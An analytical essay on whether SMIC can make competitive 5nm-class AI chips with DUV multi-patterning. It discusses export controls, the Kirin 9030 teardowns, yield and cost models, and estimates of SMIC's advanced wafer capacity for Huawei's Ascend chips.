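# Can SMIC make competitive 5nm-class AI chips without EUV lithography?

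## How SMIC makes fine circuits without EUV, and what teardowns found

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. One of those companies is Huawei, whose design arm, HiSilicon, designs the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and its Ascend AI chips. The leading contract chipmakers, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, print the finest layers of their advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm and prints each of its finest layers in several passes, which is called multi-patterning. The dispute is over whether SMIC can use this method to make AI chips near the "5nm class" in large numbers and at an acceptable cost.

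Node names such as "5nm" are trade labels for generations of manufacturing technology, not measurements of anything on the chip. Here, "5nm-class" means comparable to TSMC's N5 process in transistor density, switching speed and power use. SMIC's labels are vaguer still. N+1, N+2 and N+3 are its three generations of 7nm-class process. Outsiders can measure pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and most of the evidence about SMIC consists of a few pitch measurements.

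Huawei was formerly one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one on TSMC's first EUV process and among the first on N5, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Export controls ended that relationship in late 2020. Huawei then bought 4G-only phone processors from Qualcomm until 2023, when it returned with the Kirin 9000S, made by SMIC on N+2. SMIC also used N+2 for the Kirin 9010 and 9020, then moved to N+3 for the Kirin 9030, which arrived in the Mate 80 phones in late 2025. N+3 is still the process to judge, because the 9030's successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks an N+3 die on an N+2 die, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

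### The machines SMIC cannot buy

On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by American export rules. The department presumptively refuses licences for items uniquely required to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and judges other items case by case, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship its best EUV tools to Chinese customers, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

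Since 2023 the restrictions have also extended to DUV machines. ASML has needed a Dutch licence since 1 September 2023 to export the NXT:2000i and every later immersion scanner (scanners are the machines that expose the wafer), according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reported that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence already granted for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. US rules issued in October 2023 restricted some older scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when the buyer was an advanced factory. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

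A licence requirement is not a ban, and SMIC can keep using the scanners it already owns. But the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already delivered to China, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the government opposes the bill's reach beyond American borders, according to Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Bloomberg and Reuters.

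### What one exposure can print

A scanner projects the image of a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Light spreads as it passes through the optics, so two lines that sit too close together blur into one. ASML states the limit with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion. For a pattern of equal lines and gaps, where the smallest feature is half the pitch, it reads:

half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

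Here λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, from the mask to the chemistry, and its physical minimum is 0.25. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that its best DUV machines reach 1.35 by using a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Semiconductor Digest also gives 1.35 as the most that water allows.

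With 193 nm light, λ / NA is 193 / 1.35, or about 143 nm. Multiplying by the limiting k1 of 0.25 gives a half-pitch of 35.7 nm, so no DUV immersion scanner can print a pitch below 71.5 nm in one exposure. Real scanners fall slightly short of this limit. *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (Laser Focus World, 2008) describes a scanner that resolved a half-pitch of 38 nm, or a pitch of 76 nm, with a k1 of about 0.27. Semiconductor Digest gives a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. These old figures still hold because neither the wavelength nor the aperture has changed since.

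For EUV, the same formula gives a half-pitch of 11 nm, using a wavelength of 13.5 nm, the 0.33 aperture of ASML's standard EUV machines and the same k1 of 0.27. In theory, EUV can therefore print a pitch of 22 nm in one exposure. The tightest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so SMIC needs a way to get from 76 nm down to 32.5 nm.

### Dividing the pitch by two and by four

The crudest way is to print one set of lines, etch it, and then print a second set in the gaps. Any error in placing the second exposure then shifts half the lines sideways. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this by letting the thickness of a film, rather than a second exposure, decide where the new lines go. Starting from a pitch of 80 nm, it runs like this:

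1. The factory prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm in a sacrificial layer and trims each one to a width of 20 nm. Engineers call these lines mandrels.
2. It coats the whole surface with a film 20 nm thick, which covers the tops of the mandrels, their sides and the floor between them.
3. An etch that cuts only downwards strips the film from the tops and the floor. The film on the sides survives, as two upright walls, or spacers, for every mandrel.
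4. A selective etch removes the mandrels. The spacers remain, twice as many as the lines the scanner printed, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The spacers then act as the mask for etching the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the cycle twice. The factory etches the pattern of the first spacers into a second sacrificial layer, and the resulting lines serve as mandrels for another round of coating and etching. The final pitch is a quarter of what the scanner printed, so an 80 nm pitch could in principle become 20 nm.

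The lines are evenly spaced only if every mandrel and spacer has the right width. In the example, the gap where a mandrel stood is as wide as the mandrel, 20 nm, and the gap between neighbouring mandrels' spacers is also 20 nm (80 − 20 − 2 × 20). If the mandrels are printed 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. SAQP adds a second film and a second round of etching, each of which introduces its own errors on top of those from the first round.

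Patterning with spacers still depends on overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lands on the pattern already there. Spacers form long parallel lines joined at the ends, which the factory has to cut into the short, separate pieces a circuit needs. The cuts need their own exposures, and because one DUV exposure cannot print openings much closer together than about 76 nm, a dense layer can need several cutting masks. Each mask has to align with the existing lines, which may have shifted since the last alignment because every coating, etching and heating step between exposures strains the wafer slightly.

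Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* puts the overlay accuracy of an older scanner approved for China at 1.6 nm, against less than 1 nm for ASML's latest DUV model. The difference matters because the ordinary lines in N+3's lowest metal layer are 21.5 to 24 nm wide on a 32.5 nm pitch. That leaves about 10 nm between neighbouring lines, and 1.6 nm is about a sixth of that gap. Two masks that each miss the same reference by 1.6 nm, independently, will typically miss each other by about 2.3 nm (1.6 × √2). The export controls on newer DUV scanners therefore most affect chipmakers that rely heavily on multi-patterning. More exposures also create more chances for defects, which can lower yield.

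### What the teardowns measured

SMIC has not published what N+3 is. Outsiders know because two firms bought Huawei phones and took the processors apart.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that reverse-engineers chips, reported first. When the Kirin 9030 came out, observers disagreed over whether it used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published that December, confirmed from the chip's structure and dimensions that it used N+3, a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology that is denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges" from such a tight metal pitch, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. TechInsights sells the underlying measurements only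 to subscribers, as it does its later reconstruction of the full set of lithography masks, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

SemiAnalysis published measurements of a Kirin 9030 in June 2026. Ahmad and Wagner's team sliced the chip in two perpendicular directions, through logic and through memory, and imaged the slices with a transmission electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a late 7nm-class process that uses some EUV. The main dimensions are below, with those for N+2 calculated from the percentage reductions that Ahmad and Wagner report.

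| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Lowest metal (M0) pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistor density (millions per mm²) | not given | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Patterning leaves traces in a finished chip. SAQP tends to produce line widths that repeat in groups of four, and SADP widths that alternate between two values. Ahmad and Wagner saw the groups of four in M0 and the alternation in M1 and M2. This is consistent with the limits calculated in the previous section. To reach M0's 32.5 nm pitch with SADP, which halves the printed pitch, SMIC would have to print at 65 nm, below the physical limit of 71.5 nm. SAQP quarters the pitch, so SMIC can print at 130 nm, well above the limit. With SADP, M1 and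 M2 require printing at 76 and 80 nm, close to the limit for a single exposure. The fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors, also appear to have been made with SAQP, which would reduce a printed pitch of 128 nm to 32 nm.

Gate pitch and cell height matter most for density. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of fixed height whose width is a whole number of gate pitches, so a cell's area scales with the product of the two. From N+2 to N+3, the gate pitch fell from 63 to 57 nm and the cell height from 252 to 228 nm, a cut of 9.5% each. The same cell therefore takes up (57 × 228) / (63 × 252), or 0.82, of its old area, a reduction of about 18%. Measurements of the finished chip support this. The team compared it with die photographs of the older Kirin 9020 taken by another analyst, Kurnal, and found that the middle-sized processor cores, almost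 unchanged in design, had shrunk by about 22%. They attributed most of that to the process and the rest to layout. On-chip memory shrank by about 19%, partly because N+2's memory cells had been unusually large.

Ahmad and Wagner say that features of a few nanometres, measured from a handful of cuts, give only approximate values. In their N6 slices, for example, they measured the M2 pitch at about 43 nm but believe the true value is 40 nm. The measurement was probably high because the wires in that spot were sparse. The density figures are calculated from cell dimensions rather than by counting transistors, using a weighted average of a simple logic gate (60%) and a more complex storage cell (40%). N+3's 5% lead over N6 is the ratio of the cell heights, 240 to 228, and I would not rely on a difference that small. The conclusion that N+3's density is close to N6's and well below N5's is much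 safer, since two competing firms reached compatible conclusions from their own samples.

Transistor density figures can depend more on the counting method than on the process. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, has put the Kirin 9030 Pro at about 155 million transistors per mm², 37% above SemiAnalysis's figure for the same chip. He's figure would make N+3 look denser than a true 5nm process, since SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC's N5 at roughly 138 million.

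### Density from design

Finer lines account for only part of N+3's density. The rest comes from changes to the cell layout, which engineers plan together with the manufacturing process (design-technology co-optimization). Ahmad and Wagner point to three such changes.

N+3 uses two fins per transistor, where early processes of this type used three or four. Fewer fins make a shorter cell, but the transistor drives less current. N+3 also saves height by placing the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side. It separates neighbouring cells with an isolating break one gate pitch wide, compared with two gate pitches in older designs. The narrower break makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what lies next to it, which the factory has to control and the design software has to model.

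TSMC's N6 already has the two-fin cells and the single breaks, so SMIC's only advantage is the contact over the gate. N6 also offers designers a second set of cells, with three fins, for the parts of a chip that have to be fast. The team found no such set in the Kirin 9030, where all three sizes of processor core used the same two-fin cells. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC offers less choice because it has fewer customers and China's design software is more limited.

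Their report takes its title from a comparison with Intel. N+3's lowest metal layer, M0, has a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A, Intel's newest process. But M0 only connects points inside a cell, so how many transistors a designer can wire up also depends on all the layers above it. Intel can use looser wires because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals, and 18A also supports a 32 nm pitch. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that 18A also has gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. SMIC tightens M0 because it has fewer other ways to increase density, and by SemiAnalysis's count N+3 is still 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells.

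### Speed and power

N+3 looks best on density and less competitive on power efficiency. The Kirin 9030's fastest core runs at 2.75 GHz and draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's current low-power cores, the kind a phone uses for background work, does 20% more integer work than that core while drawing 1 watt, so it is more than five times as efficient on integer work.

Much of that gap has nothing to do with SMIC, since Apple designs better cores and builds them on processes several generations newer. Apple's M1 from 2020, which TSMC made on N5, is a fairer comparison for the 5nm question. At a similar 4.5 watts, its fast core is 57% faster than Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner find it 35% faster per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and the remaining 16% or so (1.57 / 1.35) comes from a higher clock speed. This split slightly understates N+3's disadvantage, because a core that does more per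 cycle normally uses more power per cycle, yet the M1 also runs at a higher clock speed within the same power. Denser transistors that run at lower voltage make this possible.

The move from N+2 did bring gains. The graphics processor is 70 to 79% faster than its predecessor, mostly because Huawei increased the number of compute units from four to six. The smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work, but the middle cores became 7% less efficient because their power rose faster than their speed. Neither type could hold its rated top frequency. These results come from phones, and an AI chip depends less on clock speed because it can spread its work over many slower units. But power and heat also constrain AI chips, so a weaker process directly limits their performance.

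### A possible N+4

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could, on paper, reach N5's density with the tools it has. Their hypothetical N+4 process would cut the cell height from 228 to 198 nm by running four M0 wires through each cell instead of five and by halving the isolating space between the two kinds of transistor, as Intel and TSMC have both done. The gate pitch would go from 57 to 54 nm, close to what Intel reached without EUV on its 10nm process. These changes would reduce the area per cell by another 18% and raise the density to 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's N5. Ahmad and Wagner also sketch an N+5, with power delivered from the back of the wafer, at 163.6 million.

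None of this is evidence about speed or power, and the patterning would get harder. The shorter cell would reduce the M2 pitch from 40 nm to about 35 nm. Halving the printed pitch would no longer be enough, because the scanner would have to print at 70 nm, just under the physical limit, so M2 would need SAQP. If SMIC kept its present ratio of wires to gates, M1 would shrink to 36 nm. Halving would then require printing at 72 nm, which is just above the limit but too fine for any scanner in practice. SMIC could avoid SAQP on M1 by relaxing its pitch to 54 nm, but the wiring would be less flexible. On N+3, the fins and M0 already appear to need quadruple patterning, and N+4 would add M2 and probably M1. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did, cost more and leave less margin for error.

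## Yield and cost per working chip

SMIC's extra patterning steps raise its costs because each wafer takes more work and more of the dies (the pieces of silicon cut from it) are faulty. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. N+3 yields well enough for Huawei to use it in phones, but AI chips need much larger dies, and yield drops quickly as dies get larger.

### Die size and yield

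The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on a wafer at random and that a single defect kills the die it lands on:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Multiplying them gives the average number of such defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

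The Kirin 9030 phone chip measures about 1.4 cm², according to Ahmad and Wagner. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, contains two processor dies of about 6.65 cm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. At 0.14 defects per cm², the phone die yields 82% and the AI die 39%. The AI die's yield is lower because it has 4.75 times the area, all of which has to be free of defects (0.82^4.75 ≈ 0.39).

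Epoch AI's own example assumes a worse factory, in which a phone die of 1.37 cm² yields 70%. That implies about 0.26 defects per cm². The same formula gives these yields for the two defect densities:

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 1.4 cm² | 82% | 69% |
| Ascend 950 (each of two) | 4 cm² | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (each of two) | 6.65 cm² | 39% | 18% |
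| Close to the largest printable die | 8 cm² | 33% | 12% |

A phone maker could tolerate the yield at either factory, but at the worse one more than four out of five 910C dies would be scrap. So Huawei's sales of millions of phones are only weak evidence that SMIC can make large AI dies.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepts that N+3 makes production-quality phone chips but judges it not viable for data-centre AI chips, because the process is new and the dies are much larger. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and commercial viability. Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, already uses two smaller N+3 dies of about 4 cm² each, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. At 0.14 defects per cm², the smaller dies raise the usable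 share of the wafer from 39% to 57%, but each chip contains 40% less processor silicon than a 910C.

Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the model predicts, especially when the dies are large. But a badly aligned mask can ruin a whole region of the wafer, whatever the die size.

The formula also counts every defective die as worthless, but chipmakers can often switch off a faulty core and sell the rest. AI dies suit this because they consist largely of identical cores. If cores fill 60% of a 910C-sized die and Huawei can sell the die with one core switched off, the sellable share at 0.14 defects per cm² would rise from 39% to about 61%. The 60% is an assumption, but the example shows how much a reported yield depends on what counts as a working die.

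### Reported yields

SMIC does not publish its yields. Teardowns cannot reveal them either, because phones on sale contain only chips that passed testing. The figures in circulation are analysts' estimates or come from anonymous sources.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's, according to Asia Times. If TSMC's yield was 90%, for example, SMIC's was below 30%. Chen wrote in a forum post that the Financial Times's sources were close to Chinese chip firms. Asia Times also cited chip engineers who thought SMIC might achieve yields of 50% at 7nm and 30–40% at 5nm.

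That November, in a story carried by ThePrint, Reuters reported that the Ascend 910C yielded only about 20% on N+2, citing one person briefed on the results. The older Ascend 910B yielded about 50%. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C and a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. According to Wccftech, the yield figure came from two people familiar with the matter, who said the yield had been 20% a year earlier.

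Even if these figures are accurate, it is unclear what they measure. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), the 910B and 910C can use the same die, and the 910C needs two of them. If half of all dies work and the factory pairs them without testing, a quarter of the pairs will work, and packaging losses could bring that close to 20%. Reuters' two figures may therefore describe the same die, counted singly for the 910B and in pairs for the 910C. If the later 40% also refers to pairs, about 63% of dies work, and the defect density is 0.07 per cm² instead of 0.14. This reading may well be wrong, because chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them.

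Many 910C dies came from TSMC rather than SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. The 910C's early sales are therefore poor evidence of what SMIC could make.

Analysts' later estimates are lower than 40%. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's AI chips to yield about 30% at the end of 2025, according to a press report copied into a forum thread, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. The bank cut its forecast of SMIC's AI chip revenue by more than half because of the poor yields, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs modeled SMIC's advanced processes at a 23% yield, rising to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, according to the Korean outlet Edaily. Edaily puts TSMC's 7nm yields at over 90% for some chips.

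The drop from 40% to 23% does not necessarily mean that SMIC got worse, because Goldman's figure covers its advanced processes as a group, and N+3 probably has more defects than N+2. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, describes N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. Wccftech reported an anonymous tipster's claim of 60–70% for SMIC's 5nm process, but doubted it. None of these numbers is a measurement of N+3 alone. For large AI dies, 20% to 40% seems a reasonable guess, with N+2 nearer the top.

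### Cost per working die

Customers can only use the dies that work, so those dies have to carry the cost of the whole wafer:

cost per working die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. If the wafer costs $10,000, a figure invented for illustration, and the yield is 60%, then 48 dies work and each working die costs $208. If the wafer costs 50% more and the yield falls to 40%, only 32 dies work and each costs $469, or 2.25 times as much.

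According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable 5nm and 7nm processes. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a claim that SMIC's 5nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and have one-third the yield. Wccftech attributes the claim to Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker. If both numbers were right, each working die would cost up to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's. But the claim is so close to the 2024 report that it may not be independent confirmation.

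SMIC's prices may also not reflect its costs. It could be charging extra because its customers have nowhere else to go, or too little because the government wants the chips made. The number of exposures would be a better guide to cost, but SMIC has not published it. The teardown does indicate where some of the extra cost arises. N+3 appears to use quadruple patterning in its metal layers, and Ahmad and Wagner saw no need for this in the metal layers of TSMC's N6. They conclude that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity.

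Estimates for a true 5nm process are more pessimistic. The engineers cited by Asia Times said making 5nm chips with DUV was technically possible but could cost several times as much as with EUV. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, also thought SMIC could make them with its existing machines, but at a very high cost. Both opinions date from early 2024, almost two years before N+3 appeared in a phone. N+3 is still well short of 5nm density.

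Even with these multiples, processor silicon is a small part of the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. About 143 of its 4 cm² dies fit on a wafer, and at the table's lower yield of 35%, 50 work. If the wafer costs $15,000, each working die costs $300, and the two in a chip cost $600, or 3% of the price. With a $50,000 wafer, the pair would still cost only $2,000. Memory, packaging and testing add to the cost, and a packaging failure can waste two good dies. Still, the cost of wasted silicon alone is unlikely to stop Huawei, and low yield is a bigger problem because it uses up scarce factory capacity.

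### Can Huawei and SMIC bear the cost?

The Reuters report said that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's Ascend line had become profitable at a yield of about 40%, according to Tsai and Li. Both could be true, because a 70% yield may be necessary when customers can buy cheaper chips from a competitor. Export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei can charge enough to cover the cost of many defective chips.

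The optimists' case rests mainly on this captive market, and state support strengthens it. In October 2025, Morgan Stanley upgraded SMIC's shares because of demand for Chinese AI chips and stronger policy support, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025). The bank expected margins to improve as yields rose and AI chips made up more of SMIC's revenue. Patel and colleagues similarly argue that ASML's older NXT:1980 scanners can make 7nm-class chips, and probably finer ones, if someone is willing to ignore or subsidise the poor throughput and yield.

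Subsidies do not eliminate the waste, however. According to American Affairs, SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing ASML's DUV machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields. SMIC might choose differently on commercial grounds alone. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that it devoted relatively little of its capacity to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense. A captive market also helps only inside China. Taiwan's Commercial Times expected N+3's multi-patterning to make it hard to match American AI chips on cost, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025). That cost disadvantage would matter if Huawei tried to export in volume, or if Washington let Nvidia compete freely in China again.

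The optimists also expect SMIC's yields to improve, because factories find and remove sources of defects as they process more wafers. If the Financial Times's sources were right, yield rose from 20% to 40% in a year, which would be rapid progress. Patel and colleagues expected yields to keep improving as the 7nm processes matured, and thought SMIC would very likely beat their forecasts.

Goldman's forecast is slower. For a die of constant size, raising yield from 23% to 50% by 2030 means cutting defect density by a little more than half, and reaching 75% by 2035 means cutting it by about four fifths. That seems achievable if the process stays the same. But SMIC also wants denser chips, and moving to something like N+4 would introduce new sources of defects. SMIC may have to choose between improving yields on N+3 and moving to a denser process with lower yields at first.

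### SMIC's 2026 results

SMIC's accounts are a partial test of the claim that it can afford all this. In 2025 it earned $685 million in profit on revenue of $9.3 billion, according to The Standard. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 21%. SMIC expected the margin to fall to 18–20% in the first quarter of 2026, as new capacity added to its costs, according to KrASIA.

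In the second quarter, SMIC's revenue reached $3 billion, up 36% from a year earlier, and its gross margin was 25.3%, above its forecast of 20–22%. Managers credited a better mix of products and higher average prices, according to 金融界's *高盛：中芯国际Q2业绩超预期 予港股目标价135港元* (2026), which summarises a Goldman Sachs report. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, and the company told customers to expect "fairer pricing", according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Net profit rose 262% to $479 million, according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*. In the third quarter, revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion and profit was 123.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

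So SMIC can raise prices without losing its customers, and it earns enough to support an expensive process for some time. But its results cover all its processes, and most of its wafers carry much older kinds of chip, so the results don't show whether N+2 and N+3 make money. The Standard gives an average price of $907 per wafer for 2025. SMIC counts wafers in 200 mm equivalents, so this is about $2,000 per 300 mm wafer, which is far too low for a 7nm-class wafer.

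AI drove some of the growth, but not necessarily through AI processors. According to Ma, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, cited BCD chips (which manage power), specialty memory and controllers when explaining the third quarter. AI servers need plenty of these, and factories can make them on mature processes. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) concludes from Chinese chipmakers' first-half results that they can fill their factories, raise prices and make money on mature processes, but have not closed the gap at the leading edge. SMIC's profits do not support the view of Xiang Ligang, a Beijing technology institute head quoted by Ma, that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide", since a company can earn a great deal from old processes while its newest one struggles.

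SMIC's margin might not reveal a poor Ascend yield even if its accounts listed each process separately. Contract chipmakers usually charge by the wafer, so the customer pays for the faulty dies too. If Huawei buys on those terms, it would bear most of the cost of a poor yield, and SMIC could report a healthy margin even if few of the chips worked.

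## How many AI chips SMIC can make

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough Ascend chips to meet demand. Outside estimates of how many it can make in 2026 range from about 250,000 to several million, partly because some count the silicon SMIC could produce and others count finished chips.

### From wafers to chips

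Factories measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin to process. Getting from there to finished AI chips takes several more numbers:

chips per month = wafer starts × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield / dies per chip

Suppose SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 910C. At a 40% yield, or 32 working dies per wafer, that gives 640,000 dies a month, or 7.7 million a year. Each chip uses two dies, so that is enough for 3.8 million chips. If 80% of those survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei ends up with about 3.1 million chips a year.

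The Ascend 950 uses smaller dies, so more of them fit on each wafer. Even at a 35% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would make 12 million working dies a year, enough for 4.8 million chips after packaging losses.

Patel and colleagues probably meant that SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies per year, although their September 2025 SemiAnalysis report says "millions of Ascend die per month". The monthly figure cannot be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers, at about 80 dies each, hold only 1.6 million of its dies, including the faulty ones. Tom's Hardware reported the claim as several million chips annually. Patel and colleagues also wrote in that SemiAnalysis report that SMIC's entire advanced capacity could make tens of millions of dies a year. This fits the yearly reading, since 45,000 wafers a month with 32 good dies each would yield about 17 million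 dies a year.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC starts

According to TrendForce, SMIC's total capacity reached 1.1 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 490,000 wafers of the standard 300 mm size. Only a small part of this capacity can make 7nm-class chips, and outsiders have to estimate how much.

Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Later reports suggest they were too high. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources said China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The sources said the country aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030.

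The bank UBS estimated China's advanced chipmaking capacity in 2025 at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. But UBS counts 28nm and 22nm chips as advanced, so Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, infers that SMIC's 7nm lines make considerably fewer wafers.

A new production line can produce well below its capacity for months, which may explain some of the gap between 45,000 and 20,000. SMIC has also been expanding. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. If SMIC started 2026 below 20,000 and kept to that plan, it would end the year below 40,000, well short of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast.

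The lower numbers also fit better with the competition for SMIC's wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. The Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in late 2025 to put Huawei's orders first, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a December letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025).

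Competition for those wafers could increase. Patel and colleagues point out that phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi have their chips made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Huawei and the other AI chip designers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Any designer that loses access to TSMC or Samsung will probably turn to SMIC.

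### Who made the dies in Ascend chips

Huawei's output up to 2025 is weak evidence of how many AI chips SMIC can make, because Huawei also obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, of which 653,000 would be two-die 910Cs. The chips for both years would need between 2 and 2.2 million dies, or at most 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. If nearly all the TSMC dies worked, they could have supplied every Ascend chip in both years.

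In October 2025, TechInsights also found physical evidence that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the House committee's December letter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) raises the possibility that TSMC made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. Its evidence is that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC could not make the older design in volume.

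That goes further than the evidence allows. A teardown identifies the maker of the dies only in the chips that were opened, and dies in other batches may have come from elsewhere. If the anonymous reports of SMIC's yield on the 910C are accurate, SMIC made at least some of its dies. And Huawei may have chosen smaller dies for the 950 just to improve yield. Still, the figure of 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 is not proof that SMIC can make that many.

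Whether SMIC makes any Ascend chip on N+3 is also unconfirmed. Ahmad and Wagner left Ascend chips to future teardowns. Epoch AI places the Ascend 950 on N+3 but cites no teardown. The timing makes N+3 plausible, and a teardown of a 950 would identify both the process and the manufacturer.

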